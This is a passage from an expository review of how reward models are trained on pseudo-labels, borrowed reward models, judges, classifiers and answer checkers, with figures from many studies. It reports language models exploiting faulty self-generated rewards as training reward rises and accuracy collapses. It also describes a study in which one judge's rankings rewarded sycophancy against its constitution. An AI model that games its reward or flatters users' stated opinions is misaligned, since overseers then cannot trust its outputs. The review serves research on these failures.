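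Confidence is useful only if the model's scores are comparable across prompts. This is a problem for *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which trains reward models for individual users' tastes. Its unlabelled data consists of single answers, and the model has to predict whether a given user would like each one. The usual loss constrains only the gap between two scores, so a model could give 101 to the chosen answer and 100 to the rejected answer for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. It would rank both pairs correctly, but the rejected answer to the first prompt would score far higher than the chosen answer to the second.

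PerSPL adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero, so both pairs in the example would become 0.5 and −0.5. Adding pseudo-labels lowered accuracy for users in the training set by 2.9 to 6.5 points without the penalty, but raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the penalty. The penalty had almost no effect when there were no pseudo-labels. SER also compares single scores with fixed thresholds, so in principle it has the same weakness.

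### Keeping early mistakes from spreading

A threshold does not filter out mistakes that the model makes confidently. If such a mistake enters the training data in the first round, the next model is likely to repeat it with more confidence. To limit this, PerSPL discards all the pseudo-labels after each round, resets the trainable part of the model to random values and trains it again. Before labelling new answers, it uses only a user's real comparisons to work out what each score means for that user, and it abstains when the result is unclear. A wrong pseudo-label can still influence the next round, but it doesn't stay in the dataset indefinitely.

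*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and makes labels hard to change. Its generative reward model judges each pair eight times during a pass through the data. A vote for one answer counts as +1 and a vote for the other as −1. The method averages the votes, adds the average of the labels from earlier passes, and uses the sign of the total as the new pseudo-label. If the total is zero, the pair gets no label in that pass. Reinforcement learning then rewards verdicts that match the label and penalises the others. Matching verdicts also get a small bonus if their written critiques resemble the rest.

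The memory is very strong at first. In the second pass, the earlier average is usually +1 or −1, so a vote of seven to one against the old label cannot change that label. Even a unanimous vote only brings the total to zero. This preserves both right and wrong labels, so it is likely to help only if most of the first labels are right. When Liang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels against human ones, accuracy was 80.25% at the start and 91.5% after 320 training steps.

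For the language model Qwen3-8B, the full method raised the average score on five benchmarks from 70.9 to 73.5. Without the memory, the score was 70.4, slightly worse than with no training. Majority voting, without the memory or the bonus for similar critiques, reached 71.7. One possible explanation is that rewarding similar critiques reinforces whatever the model currently outputs, which does harm when the labels are unstable. Training on human labels scored 72.5, which was lower than the full method but higher than the pseudo-labels without the critique bonus, at 72.2.

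In GRAM-R², the reward model picks the better answer by majority vote over several attempts, and a second model, trained on explanations written by people, supplies the reasons for the choice. The reward model then trains on both the choices and the reasons. It scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests reward models on subtle differences between answers, compared with 84.1% when it trained on its own reasons and 80.4% when it trained without reasons.

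Much of GRAM-R²'s advantage therefore comes from the explanations. But the second model writes an explanation for whichever label it receives, without checking the label, so wrong labels are justified too. A scoring rule picks the explanation most specific to the pair, which removes vague text but would not catch a detailed argument for the worse answer. Protection against wrong labels still depends on the vote and the confidence filter.

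### The human labels that remain

All of these methods use more outside information than their descriptions suggest. This is explicit in West-of-N, where half the training pairs are human. SER's 15% figure excludes the chosen answers from a separate 30% of the preference data, which Huang and colleagues use to fine-tune the underlying language model before training any reward model. Those answers carry information about people's choices. Comparing SER with its own starting model is still fair, because both begin from the same fine-tuned model, but a developer with labels for only 15% of the pairs could not reproduce the whole procedure.

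GRAM-R² begins with 40,500 examples with written human feedback and about a million other labelled pairs. Self-training adds 1.5 million pseudo-labelled examples. When Wang and colleagues left out the million labelled pairs, the RM-Bench score fell from 85.7% to 82.6%, still higher than the 79.2% scored by a generative reward model trained on those pairs without reasons or unlabelled data. This is good evidence for the method, although the model in that test still learned from the human feedback.

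Liang and colleagues describe ConsistRM as needing no human annotation, but they used human labels to help choose its training data. They removed every pair on which all eight of the starting model's verdicts matched the human label, leaving only pairs that the model got wrong at least once. Without labels, a developer could remove the pairs with unanimous verdicts but could not tell which of those verdicts were right. The pseudo-labels come from the model, but the published results come from self-training on problems that human labels had shown to be difficult for it.

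Most of PerSPL's information about which answers are good predates the loop. The method starts with real comparisons from each user, from as few as nine for a new user to 150 for a user in the main training set. Xu and colleagues also represent every answer by the internal state of an existing reward model, Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2, which stays frozen, and they train only a small layer on top.

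The source of the unlabelled answers also matters. In a test with 20% of the labels deliberately reversed, PerSPL's self-training added 3.2 points when the unlabelled answers came from the same language models as the labelled ones, but only 0.7 when they came from two other models. Pseudo-labels seem to be most useful for answers similar to those people have already labelled.

Self-training can still produce real gains when the labelling budget is limited. In one of SER's tests, a reward model trained on 60% of the human labels plus pseudo-labels reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with 70.5% for one trained on all the human labels. But there is no good evidence here that a reward model can improve from its own judgments alone.

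### When self-generated rewards collapse

Self-training of language models has often failed in longer runs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards in reinforcement learning, including several in which a language model supplies its own reward. In a common version, the model answers a mathematics problem many times, and every answer that matches the majority earns a reward. In one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another, the share of correct answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the training reward rose.

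The outcome depends on how long training runs and how much data it covers. On a small set of competition problems, majority voting raised one model's score from 12.9 to 40.2. On full training sets, every self-generated reward in one study eventually collapsed, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In a study of three models, overall accuracy held steady or rose even though the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%.

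These figures do not carry over directly to reward models, because the runs trained language models to write answers. During reinforcement learning, a language model's answers change and can shift towards whatever a faulty reward favours. SER, GRAM-R² and PerSPL label answers from a fixed pool, so training cannot produce new answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Repeated West-of-N has less protection, because each round's answers come from a language model trained on the previous reward model's scores.

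ConsistRM most closely resembles the failed runs, since it also uses reinforcement learning on a model's own majority votes. It also lacks a safeguard that mathematics problems provide. At the start of one mathematics run, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer rarely matched the wrong majority and so usually, and correctly, earned nothing. Preference pairs allow only two verdicts. If the majority picks the worse answer, every vote for it earns a reward and every vote against it a penalty. All the rewards for that pair are then wrong, so labels that were right 37% of the time would give rewards that were right 37% of the time.

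Even so, the accuracy of ConsistRM's labels was still rising at step 320, whereas the rewards in the mathematics run had dropped to 0.48 before that step. Steps in different experiments are hard to compare, but the memory and the high accuracy of the first labels may explain the difference.

According to Gupta and Joshi, techniques that stabilise training without an outside signal delay the collapse but cannot correct a majority that is consistently wrong. Small amounts of outside checking work much better. In one study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random. In another, only 25% to 39% of the answers approved by a checking tool were right. Giving approved answers extra weight in the vote still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using the tool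 as a hard filter made the results worse.

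## Borrowing a reward model trained on other data

A developer can avoid relying on the target model's own judgments by filtering with a reward model trained on other data, as the ALMoST project did in 2023. The project's published figures allow an estimate of how much the borrowed model contributed.

### How ALMoST made and filtered its pairs

Kim and colleagues wanted to train an assistant without collecting human preference labels or copying a commercial model such as ChatGPT. They started from LLaMA, a family of language models with no training in following instructions, and steered it by placing a few example conversations before each prompt. They assumed that a larger model with more and better examples would write better answers, and ranked five set-ups on that basis:

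1. 30 billion parameters, with three fuller examples written for the project
2. 30 billion parameters, with five standard examples
3. 13 billion parameters, with three standard examples
4. 7 billion parameters, with three standard examples
5. 7 billion parameters, with one standard example

All five set-ups answered about 10,000 machine-written prompts. In any pair of answers to the same prompt, the one from the higher-ranked set-up counts as chosen, regardless of content. Each prompt has five answers, which make ten pairs, so there could be up to about 100,000 pairs in total.

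The ranking is much more reliable at the top than at the bottom. When GPT-4 compared each set-up with another assistant, Alpaca, the top-ranked set-up won 77 of 160 comparisons, the second 39 and the third 17. The fourth and fifth won 12 each, so a label that puts the fourth above the fifth is probably little better than chance.

Even a strong set-up sometimes writes a bad answer, and the heuristic filter targets the obvious cases. It discards answers that contain or begin with phrases such as "I don't know" or "well". It also requires the chosen answer to be longer than at least one of two thresholds: the length of the rejected answer, or M − S/2, where M is the mean length of the five answers and S is their standard deviation. Very short answers were often failed generations, so this rule removes a short chosen answer unless the rejected one is even shorter. An answer of ordinary length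 can still beat a longer one, so the reward model does not simply learn to prefer length. The length rule removed one pair in which the 13-billion model responded to a question about the moon with "What would you like to know?" while a 7-billion model gave real facts.

Neither rule checks whether an answer is correct. When asked about the main language of South America, the top set-up wrongly added 410 million and 17.7 million Spanish speakers to get 537 million, while a 7-billion-parameter model just answered "Spanish." A preference pair that marks the top set-up's answer as chosen satisfies both rules.

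In the last step, Kim and colleagues applied an agreement filter using the StackExchange reward model, which they called the "As-is RM". This model was trained on about 20,000 pairs of answers that the site's users had voted on. After both filters, 13,687 pairs remained.

### How much the borrowed model added

Kim and colleagues tested the resulting reward model on human comparisons of helpfulness from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic.

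| Training data or rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 59.4% |
| StackExchange pairs only | 63.7% |
| Synthetic pairs, both filters | 65.2% |
| Synthetic pairs, As-is RM removed | 63.3% |
| Synthetic pairs, heuristic filter removed | 55.5% |
| All 43,835 human pairs | 71.8% |

The paper does not make clear whether the 55.5% row lacks only the heuristic filter or both filters. It reports a drop of about 10 points from removing the heuristic filter, which is closer to the fall from 65.2% (9.7 points) than the fall from 63.3% (7.8 points), so each row probably removes one filter from the full pipeline. On either reading, the As-is RM adds 1.9 points. Without error bars, it is hard to rule out that some of this small gain is chance.

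If the rows are separate, the As-is RM did badly as the only filter. It kept only pairs that agreed with its own ranking, yet the reward model trained on those pairs did worse than a rule that always picks the longer answer. Kim and colleagues mention that noisy pairs made training unstable, which may partly explain the result.

The synthetic data also added little to the StackExchange pairs. Using a reward model trained only on StackExchange would have lowered the score by just 1.5 points. Still, the combination beat either source alone, as one would expect if the two contain different information.

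A filter can improve the labels much more than it improves the reward model. If 70% of the synthetic labels were right, the As-is RM ranked 63.7% of the pairs correctly, and their errors were independent, then 80% of the kept labels would be right. But the filter would also discard 45% of the pairs, and training on many pairs already averages out some of the random noise. A ten-point gain in label accuracy could therefore easily shrink to two points in the trained model.

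### Human votes from another setting

The As-is RM avoids the circularity because it was trained on votes that people cast before the project began. It scores only the text of an answer, while the synthetic labels depend only on which set-up wrote it. A label is wrong when a strong set-up happens to write a poor answer, and there is no particular reason to expect the As-is RM to misjudge the same pair.

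However, a developer who borrows a reward model still has to trust whoever labelled that model's training data. The As-is RM's labels came from people, but those people were voting on forum answers rather than on an assistant's replies.

Later work suggests that such votes transfer surprisingly well. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange. It scored lower than ArmoRM, a released general-purpose reward model, on RewardBench (84.4% against 89.8%), but higher on human preferences from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena (62.8% against 60.2%). A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 62.9% on the Chatbot Arena test.

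As the training data grew to 15 million pairs, the models kept getting better at spotting flawed answers, and the largest also improved on questions with a definite right answer. But none improved steadily at predicting subjective preferences. A pipeline like ALMoST's, which mostly compares open-ended answers, might therefore gain little from a filter trained on far more StackExchange data.

Developers can also start training from an existing reward model's weights instead of using that model to filter data. When Wang and colleagues did this with the forum-trained 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on one test of misleading answers rose from 78.9% to 86.6% with about 7,000 new pairs. With about 800,000, it rose only from 83.4% to 85.7%. This method keeps every new pair, including those with wrong labels.

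### Skywork-Reward and the labels behind it

In later pipelines, the labels can be several steps removed from people. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) selected about 82,000 pairs from a pool of about 378,000 taken from seven public datasets. The selected set is usually called Skywork 80K.

| Labeller | Pairs selected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 59,539 | 73% |
| People | 13,930 | 17% |
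| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |

The ArmoRM pairs come from Magpie, a group of datasets in which Llama models wrote both the prompts and the answers. ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected answers. Liu and colleagues then averaged each pair's two ArmoRM scores and kept the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of the rest.

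An agreement filter based on ArmoRM would have kept every one of these pairs, because ArmoRM had supplied the labels. The average score selects pairs in which both answers are good, which may well be useful, but it does not check whether the label is right.

ArmoRM also often rated answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion models. Liu and colleagues judged this to be an error and subtracted 0.1 from the smaller model's scores and 0.05 from those of the older 70-billion model. Only 42 pairs from the smallest model reached the final collection. The correction rests on the same assumption as ALMoST's labels, that larger models write better answers. ALMoST used a borrowed reward model to correct for cases where that assumption failed, while Liu and colleagues used the assumption to correct the borrowed reward model's scores. The adjustment could not repair a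 wrong label, because both answers in a Magpie pair come from the same model and their scores change by the same amount.

ArmoRM's labels came from both people and machines. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained it to predict 19 ratings, such as helpfulness and correctness, and to weight them according to the prompt. People had rated the 35,000 examples from the HelpSteer dataset, and GPT-4 had rated the 240,000 from UltraFeedback. The underlying network came from an earlier reward model by Dong and colleagues, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had labeled more than half of the pairs in their collection of about 700,000. Many of the preferences that Skywork-Reward took from ArmoRM therefore probably originated with OpenAI's models.

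*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reuses these labels by training a new reward model partly on a cleaned version of Skywork 80K. Other released models are also often trained on data of mixed origin. According to *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), InternLM2's reward models learned from 2.4 million human and machine labels, and one version of WorldPM was trained on 15 million forum pairs and then on UltraFeedback. A developer who uses such a model to check GPT-4's labels may be relying partly on GPT-4's own judgments.

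Selection improved the Skywork models' RewardBench scores slightly. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 91.8 with all 378,000 pairs to 92.5 with the selected ones, and the 27-billion-parameter model's rose from 92.6 to 93.8. Liu and colleagues did not test a random selection of the same size. Selection also cut Magpie's share of the data from 93% to 73%, so the gain may come from the new balance rather than from ArmoRM's scores.

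Both models beat ArmoRM, which scored 90.8, but their whole lead came from Chat Hard, the category with deceptively good wrong answers. There they scored 87.3 and 91.4 against ArmoRM's 76.8, while in the other three categories they were slightly behind. The gain most likely came from the GPT-4-labelled pairs, whose rejected answers look sound but contain specific errors. ArmoRM labelled most of the mathematics pairs, and the new models did not overtake it at reasoning. This fits the idea that a target model mostly improves on its labeller where other data adds information, though this is not a strict limit. After Liu and colleagues removed about 5,000 training prompts found to overlap with the benchmark and retrained, the larger model passed ArmoRM on reasoning and safety by 0.8 points each.

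Filtering by ArmoRM's scores had also excluded some useful pairs. In a later round, Liu and colleagues used several language models to reduce the collection to 66,000 pairs, then added back 20,000 Magpie pairs that they had discarded. The additions raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 94.9 to 95.5 and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 96.3 to 96.8. Liu and colleagues were not sure whether scores this high reflected better reward models or overfitting to the benchmark.

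For pairs about safety, they used an earlier version of their own reward model instead of a borrowed one. It already ranked most ordinary safety pairs correctly, so they dropped those pairs because the model had little left to learn from them. For adversarial prompts, which are written to trick a model into unsafe answers, they kept only the pairs that the earlier model ranked correctly. Training on all the adversarial pairs had damaged general performance more than it improved safety, while training on the filtered ones improved safety with almost no loss of general performance. When the target model filters its own training data, it usually discards the pairs that would correct it most, but in this case some of those corrections harmed its performance elsewhere. For their next collection, Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues relied partly on the separate "gold" model described earlier.

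### The preference-difference filter

A filter that scores pairs with a separate reward model is not necessarily borrowed. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, rank pairs by their preference difference:

PD = |R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)|

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and R is an initial reward model. Lin and colleagues train R on the human-labelled pairs that they then use it to filter, so the filter is an earlier version of the reward model they want to train. They keep the pairs with the largest differences.

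The formula ignores the label. In the example about the blue sky, the scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give a PD of 0.8 whichever answer the label marks as chosen. The formula therefore filters by confidence, and a mislabelled pair is kept if the gap is wide enough. That may happen less often than you would expect from the formula, because R has already trained on the labels and most of its wide gaps probably agree with them.

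The theoretical argument starts from the fact that people disagree. If a share p of people prefer y₁, an ideal loss would count both verdicts, weighted by p and 1 − p. The usual loss counts only the recorded one. For a single pair in which y₁ is marked as chosen, the squared difference between the two losses is

(1 − p)² × (score gap)²

Lin and colleagues average this over the data and separate it into two factors:

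[Var(p) + (1 − E(p))²] × E[(score gap)²]

Lin and colleagues keep pairs with wide gaps because the first factor is small when the values of p are high and similar. But wide gaps also make the second factor larger. Separating the two factors is valid only if p is unrelated to the gap, and they estimate p from the gap. If p = σ(gap), the squared difference for a single pair is 0 at a gap of 0, 0.072 at 1, 0.057 at 2 and 0.020 at 3. That is a reason to prefer a gap of 3 to a gap of 1, but not to discard pairs with gaps near zero.

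The experiments are more convincing. Lin and colleagues trained reward models on between 40% and 90% of the HH-RLHF training pairs, selected either by PD or at random. They then used these reward models to train three language models, and GPT-4 compared the language models' answers with the chosen answers in the dataset. The table gives the best win rate for each method.

| Language model | All pairs | Best random selection | Best PD selection |
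|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The random control matters because discarding pairs at random also helped Mistral. PD selection did better in all three cases, and did best when it kept 40% to 60% of the pairs.

But the reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs hardly changed. Their "calibrated accuracy" rose, which is the average of σ(score gap), or the accuracy they would have if their probabilities were right. Training on wide-gap pairs may simply have made them more confident. This could still help in reinforcement learning by giving the language model a clearer signal. That would reconcile these results with the earlier finding that filtering human labels by confidence made a reward model worse.

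### Borrowed models compared with home-made ones

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compare borrowed filters with filters trained on the data being cleaned. Their borrowed filter is a committee of six released reward models, and it removes a pair if more than half of them prefer the rejected answer. The other filter averages the score gaps of eight reward models trained on the target dataset and removes the pairs with the lowest averages. Yeh and Li then trained Llama 3 8B on the remaining pairs by direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a reward model. A separate reward model scored the results.

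| Dataset | No filter | Home-made filter | Borrowed committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 6.33 | 7.29 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.25 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 8.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 6.83 |

The borrowed committee did better than the home-made filter on all four datasets, even though Yeh and Li tried four removal rates for the home-made filter and reported the best. The scoring model may share some preferences with the committee, which would bias the scores in the committee's favour. When GPT-4o compared the answers, the committee still did better on three of the four datasets.

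Reversing the suspect labels gave lower scores on every dataset than removing the pairs. The committee's disagreement was apparently strong enough evidence to justify removing a pair, but not reversing its label.

One result suggests that the training runs may vary a lot, so all these figures warrant caution. When Yeh and Li removed a pair only if all six models objected, the score on PKU-SafeRLHF fell to 3.27, far below the 6.32 with no filter. This rule removes only some of the pairs that the majority rule removes, and it is hard to see why removing fewer suspect pairs would do so much damage. The study also measured trained language models, and a new reward model might respond differently to the same filter.

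Some developers still prefer to filter with their own model. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), a project on reward models for images and text, trains an initial model on its own data and keeps a public pair only if that model's prediction matches the label. It then retrains on the filtered data and repeats the process, filtering the older training data again each round.

### Choosing and setting a borrowed reward model

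The first step is to have people label a few hundred pairs from the target domain, ideally drawn at random from the synthetic dataset and shown without their synthetic labels. Their labels show what share of the synthetic labels are right, and how often each candidate filter agrees with the right ones and with the wrong ones.

Published scores are a poor substitute for testing a reward model on one's own domain, because a model can be much weaker in one domain than another. In *GRAM* (2025), two reward models were trained on the same 5,000 labelled summary pairs, but one had also seen unlabelled summaries in an early stage of training. That model reached 74.7% on a summarisation test, and the other reached 67.4%. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) advises people to check its reward models on their own domain before using them to filter content or train language models. The subject of the training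 data is not a reliable guide either, since the model trained on StackExchange's mathematics board did well on general preferences.

A less accurate candidate can be a better filter if its errors are independent of the errors in the labels. In the earlier example, with 70% of the labels right, a 75% accurate filter with independent errors left 87.5% of the kept labels right. A filter that ranks 80% of pairs correctly but agrees with half of the wrong labels would leave only 81% right. However, it would keep 80% of the pairs instead of 60%, so it might be preferable when data is scarce. It also makes sense to avoid candidates whose training labels came from the same source as the new labels.

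Thresholds do not carry over between reward models, because the models use different scales. When Wang and colleagues trained ArmoRM's weighting network, they multiplied the scores by a factor that started at 100. Without a multiplier, a score gap of 0.05 between two responses gives a preference probability of 0.51, and a confidence filter with τ = 0.6 would discard the pair. With a multiplier of 100, the same gap gives 0.99. A developer can fit the multiplier on the human-labelled sample, or choose the threshold that keeps a desired share of pairs.

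The following invented example shows how the choice might look for a sample of 400 pairs, 280 of them with right labels.

| Threshold τ | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 280 | 120 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 210 | 30 | 87.5% |
| 0.7 | 150 | 15 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 70 | 6 | 92% |

A threshold of 0.5 removes three-quarters of the wrong labels and a quarter of the right ones. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 discards more than half of the remaining data, and the apparent improvement is so small that one or two pairs could reverse it. Even at 0.5, the estimate that a quarter of the wrong labels pass has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, because it is based on only 120 pairs. If the developer tries many models and thresholds on one sample, the best combination will look better than it is, so the developer should hold back part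 of the sample for a final check.

Using no filter should be one of the options. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), which trains a reward model on machine-written judgements, got better results from using all the judgements than from discarding those that contradicted the human label. Developers who trust their labels more than the scoring model may want to reverse the rule. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) drops machine-made pairs when a baseline reward model gives the label a probability of 0.8 or more, and keeps those on which the baseline is uncertain or wrong. This rule would keep the correctly labelled sky pair that a confidence filter with τ = 0.8 discarded, but if the labels are noisy, most of the pairs it keeps would be mislabelled.

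After filtering the full dataset, the developer should have people label some of the discarded pairs. At τ = 0.5 in the example, the filter discards 70 right labels and 90 wrong ones, so about 44% of the discarded labels should be right. A much higher share in the full dataset would mean the filter is doing worse than it did on the sample.

Comparing discard rates across topics, answer lengths and source models also helps. Early in training, WorldPM correctly ranked 82% of the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. A borrowed filter with that weakness would discard many correctly labeled pairs in which the shorter answer is better. If one group of pairs loses far more correct labels than the others, the developer can set a lower threshold for that group or leave it unfiltered.

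## Borrowing a judge, a classifier or an automatic checker

A reward model learns to rank answers from preference pairs, so a developer who borrows one also relies on the judgments in those pairs. Other tools can filter the data using knowledge from other sources. A language model judge has learned from its pretraining text and its later training as an assistant. A safety classifier has learned from examples labeled safe or unsafe. A program that checks answers uses a reference answer, a set of tests or the rules of arithmetic.

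### Labels from written principles

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge labels the pairs in place of people, so a developer can start with no preference data. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. The developer first writes a set of principles, called a constitution. A language model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, and the developer fine-tunes it on the rewritten answers. The model then writes two answers to each new prompt, and a judge given one of the principles picks the answer that follows it better. The developer trains a reward model on these choices and uses it for reinforcement learning.

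No step needs an existing reward model, but the method still depends on human judgments. Anthropic used AI feedback instead of new human labels for harmlessness, but it kept human comparisons for helpfulness and started from a language model that had already learned from human feedback. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align their models, quotes Anthropic's account of how it trained the reward models for an earlier assistant. They learned first from votes on StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and then from crowdworkers' comparisons, except those where the worker had only the weakest preference. A judge that comes out of such training may fall back on those preferences wherever the principles leave room for interpretation. Their influence on any one label is hard to measure because training mixes them with everything else the model has learned.

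Some developers use a judge without a constitution. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the language model DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times. DeepSeek averaged the four judgments and kept only the 66,000 pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. This confidence filter doesn't remove biases that V3 shows in all four judgments.

Written rules can improve on a judge's own preferences. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) compared several ways of labelling safety pairs for a new reward model. Using the full set of rules worked better than asking GPT-4 directly which answer was better, and using five rules drawn at random for each comparison worked about as well as asking directly. The choice of rules also matters. When GPT-4 chose the five rules, the result was worse than when it was asked directly.

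A reward model trained on a modest amount of human data can also outperform a general judge. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how Nvidia first had a judge rank answers for synthetic preference pairs. Nvidia later switched to a reward model it had trained on 10,000 human-labelled examples, because that model ranked answers more accurately.

### A judge that departs from its constitution

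Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, measured what judges reward when a constitution guides them. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 behaviours, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They worked with 89 of these, mostly the ones that varied enough in their tests. Three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored a set of answers on these items and also ranked the answers under the constitution's guidance. For each model, Gaebler and colleagues then fitted a reward that predicts the rankings from the scores:

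reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

Here each s is an answer's score on one item, and each w is the weight that best fits the rankings.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, which in this study means changing an assessment to suit the user's stated opinion. Sycophancy should therefore have a negative weight in the reward fitted to each model's rankings. The weight was negative for GPT-OSS, near zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma. The reward fitted to Gemma's rankings therefore favours the more sycophantic of two answers that score the same on every other item.

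The items overlap, so the sign of a single weight is imperfect evidence of what a model prefers. But the item seems to capture the behaviour. Gaebler and colleagues penalised it more heavily and fine-tuned each model on the highest-reward answers. The models' ratings of a poem or a mathematical solution then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

An agreement filter run by Gemma would probably have kept the sycophantic labels, because Gemma produced them. The fault was visible because the constitution makes clear whether the weight should be positive or negative. Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version that allows no positive weight on an undesirable behaviour and no negative weight on a desirable one. The written principles then serve as both the judge's instructions and a check on how it followed them.

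Restricting a reward model to a list of items can also keep out some biases that nobody has looked for. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues flipped labels to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the language models they helped train, while the rubric rewards passed on very little. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their gender, but no item for which gender benefits, so the reward can encode little of the stereotype. The same restriction also prevents the reward model from learning legitimate preferences that the items don't cover.

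### Classifiers for one property

A classifier measures a narrower property than a reward model does, and that property may not be the one the preference labels record. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as a safety classifier on 92,840 pairs from two public datasets. It kept a pair only if the chosen answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe, which left 10,931 pairs, or 11.8%. In one dataset, 82.2% of the chosen answers were unsafe, because the annotators had marked the safer answer even when neither was safe. In the other, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe.

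That filter prepared data for training a language model to refuse harmful requests, where it makes sense. Applied to a reward model's training data, it would throw away many correct labels, because the less harmful of two harmful answers is still the better one. A reward model will have to rank pairs like that during reinforcement learning.

*SAFER* (2025) uses the safety-related features of an existing reward model to filter preference data for training new ones. It finds these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into more interpretable features. It then scores each preference pair by these features and removes the worst-scoring pairs. Two new reward models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, reached their best safety scores, 94.20 and 96.46, when the filter removed 4% of the pairs. At that level, the method beat random removal and removal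 by ordinary reward scores.

Removing more pairs lowered the safety scores again, and the filter based on reward scores showed a similar pattern. *SAFER* attributes the drop to the loss of rare borderline cases that help a reward model generalise. The 4% figure is the best of several removal rates on the same benchmark, so the real advantage may be a little smaller.

The choice of ready-made classifier may matter less than expected. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains reasoning models on their own filtered answers, got nearly the same results after replacing the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 with WildGuard. This is reassuring, but two classifiers that miss the same harmful answers would also give similar results.

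Missed answers are a particular problem when the filtered data will train another classifier. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) filters such data by a majority vote of several language models. The filter drops an example if the vote contradicts its label with enough confidence, and also drops every example labelled unsafe that the voting models do not recognise as unsafe. Some of those labels are wrong, but others mark harmful text that current models miss, and these examples are the most useful for training a new classifier.

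### Programs that check answers

When a task has a definite answer, a reference answer can supply the information the filter lacks. For the reward model in the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance sampled several answers to each prompt and had existing vision-language models compare them with the known correct answer. Comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than solving the problem, so these models can label answers to problems that they might get wrong themselves. There is no such reference for choosing between the two explanations of the blue sky if both are correct and people just prefer one.

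Checkers make mistakes even when they have a reference answer, and the kind of mistake matters for preference pairs. Gupta and Joshi report a test on mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

Suppose half of all answers are correct, errors on different answers are unrelated, and the developer pairs each accepted answer with a rejected one. With the rule-based checker, every chosen answer is correct, but so are about 9% of the rejected answers. With the language model, about 6% of the pairs have a wrong answer chosen over a correct one. In another 37%, both answers are correct or both are wrong.

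The rule-based checker never reverses a label in this example, but its errors may still do harm because they follow a pattern. If it rejects "1/2" when the reference is "0.5", the reward model learns to prefer one notation to the other. These checkers are much weaker outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that they recognised only 35% to 58% of the correct answers to general science questions. Unit tests for code tend to make the opposite error, accepting programs that fail in cases the tests do not cover.

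### What a vote can and cannot remove

Developers often combine several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel. Suppose a judge's error on a pair is the sum of a part s that all the judges share and a part e of its own, and that these parts are unrelated. For the average of k judges,

variance of the error = Var(s) + Var(e)/k

Adding judges shrinks the second term and leaves the first untouched. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then k judges are worth

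k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. This is how Kohli found that nine judges were worth about two. On the preference pairs in that study, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.3.

The panel's majority vote was right on 92.7% of those pairs, while its best member was right on 95.5%. A developer would need gold labels to identify that member. In another of Kohli's tests, asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between them from 0.39 to 0.46. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge computer-use agents, found that a vote of the three best judges beat the best one by only about a point, at several times the cost.

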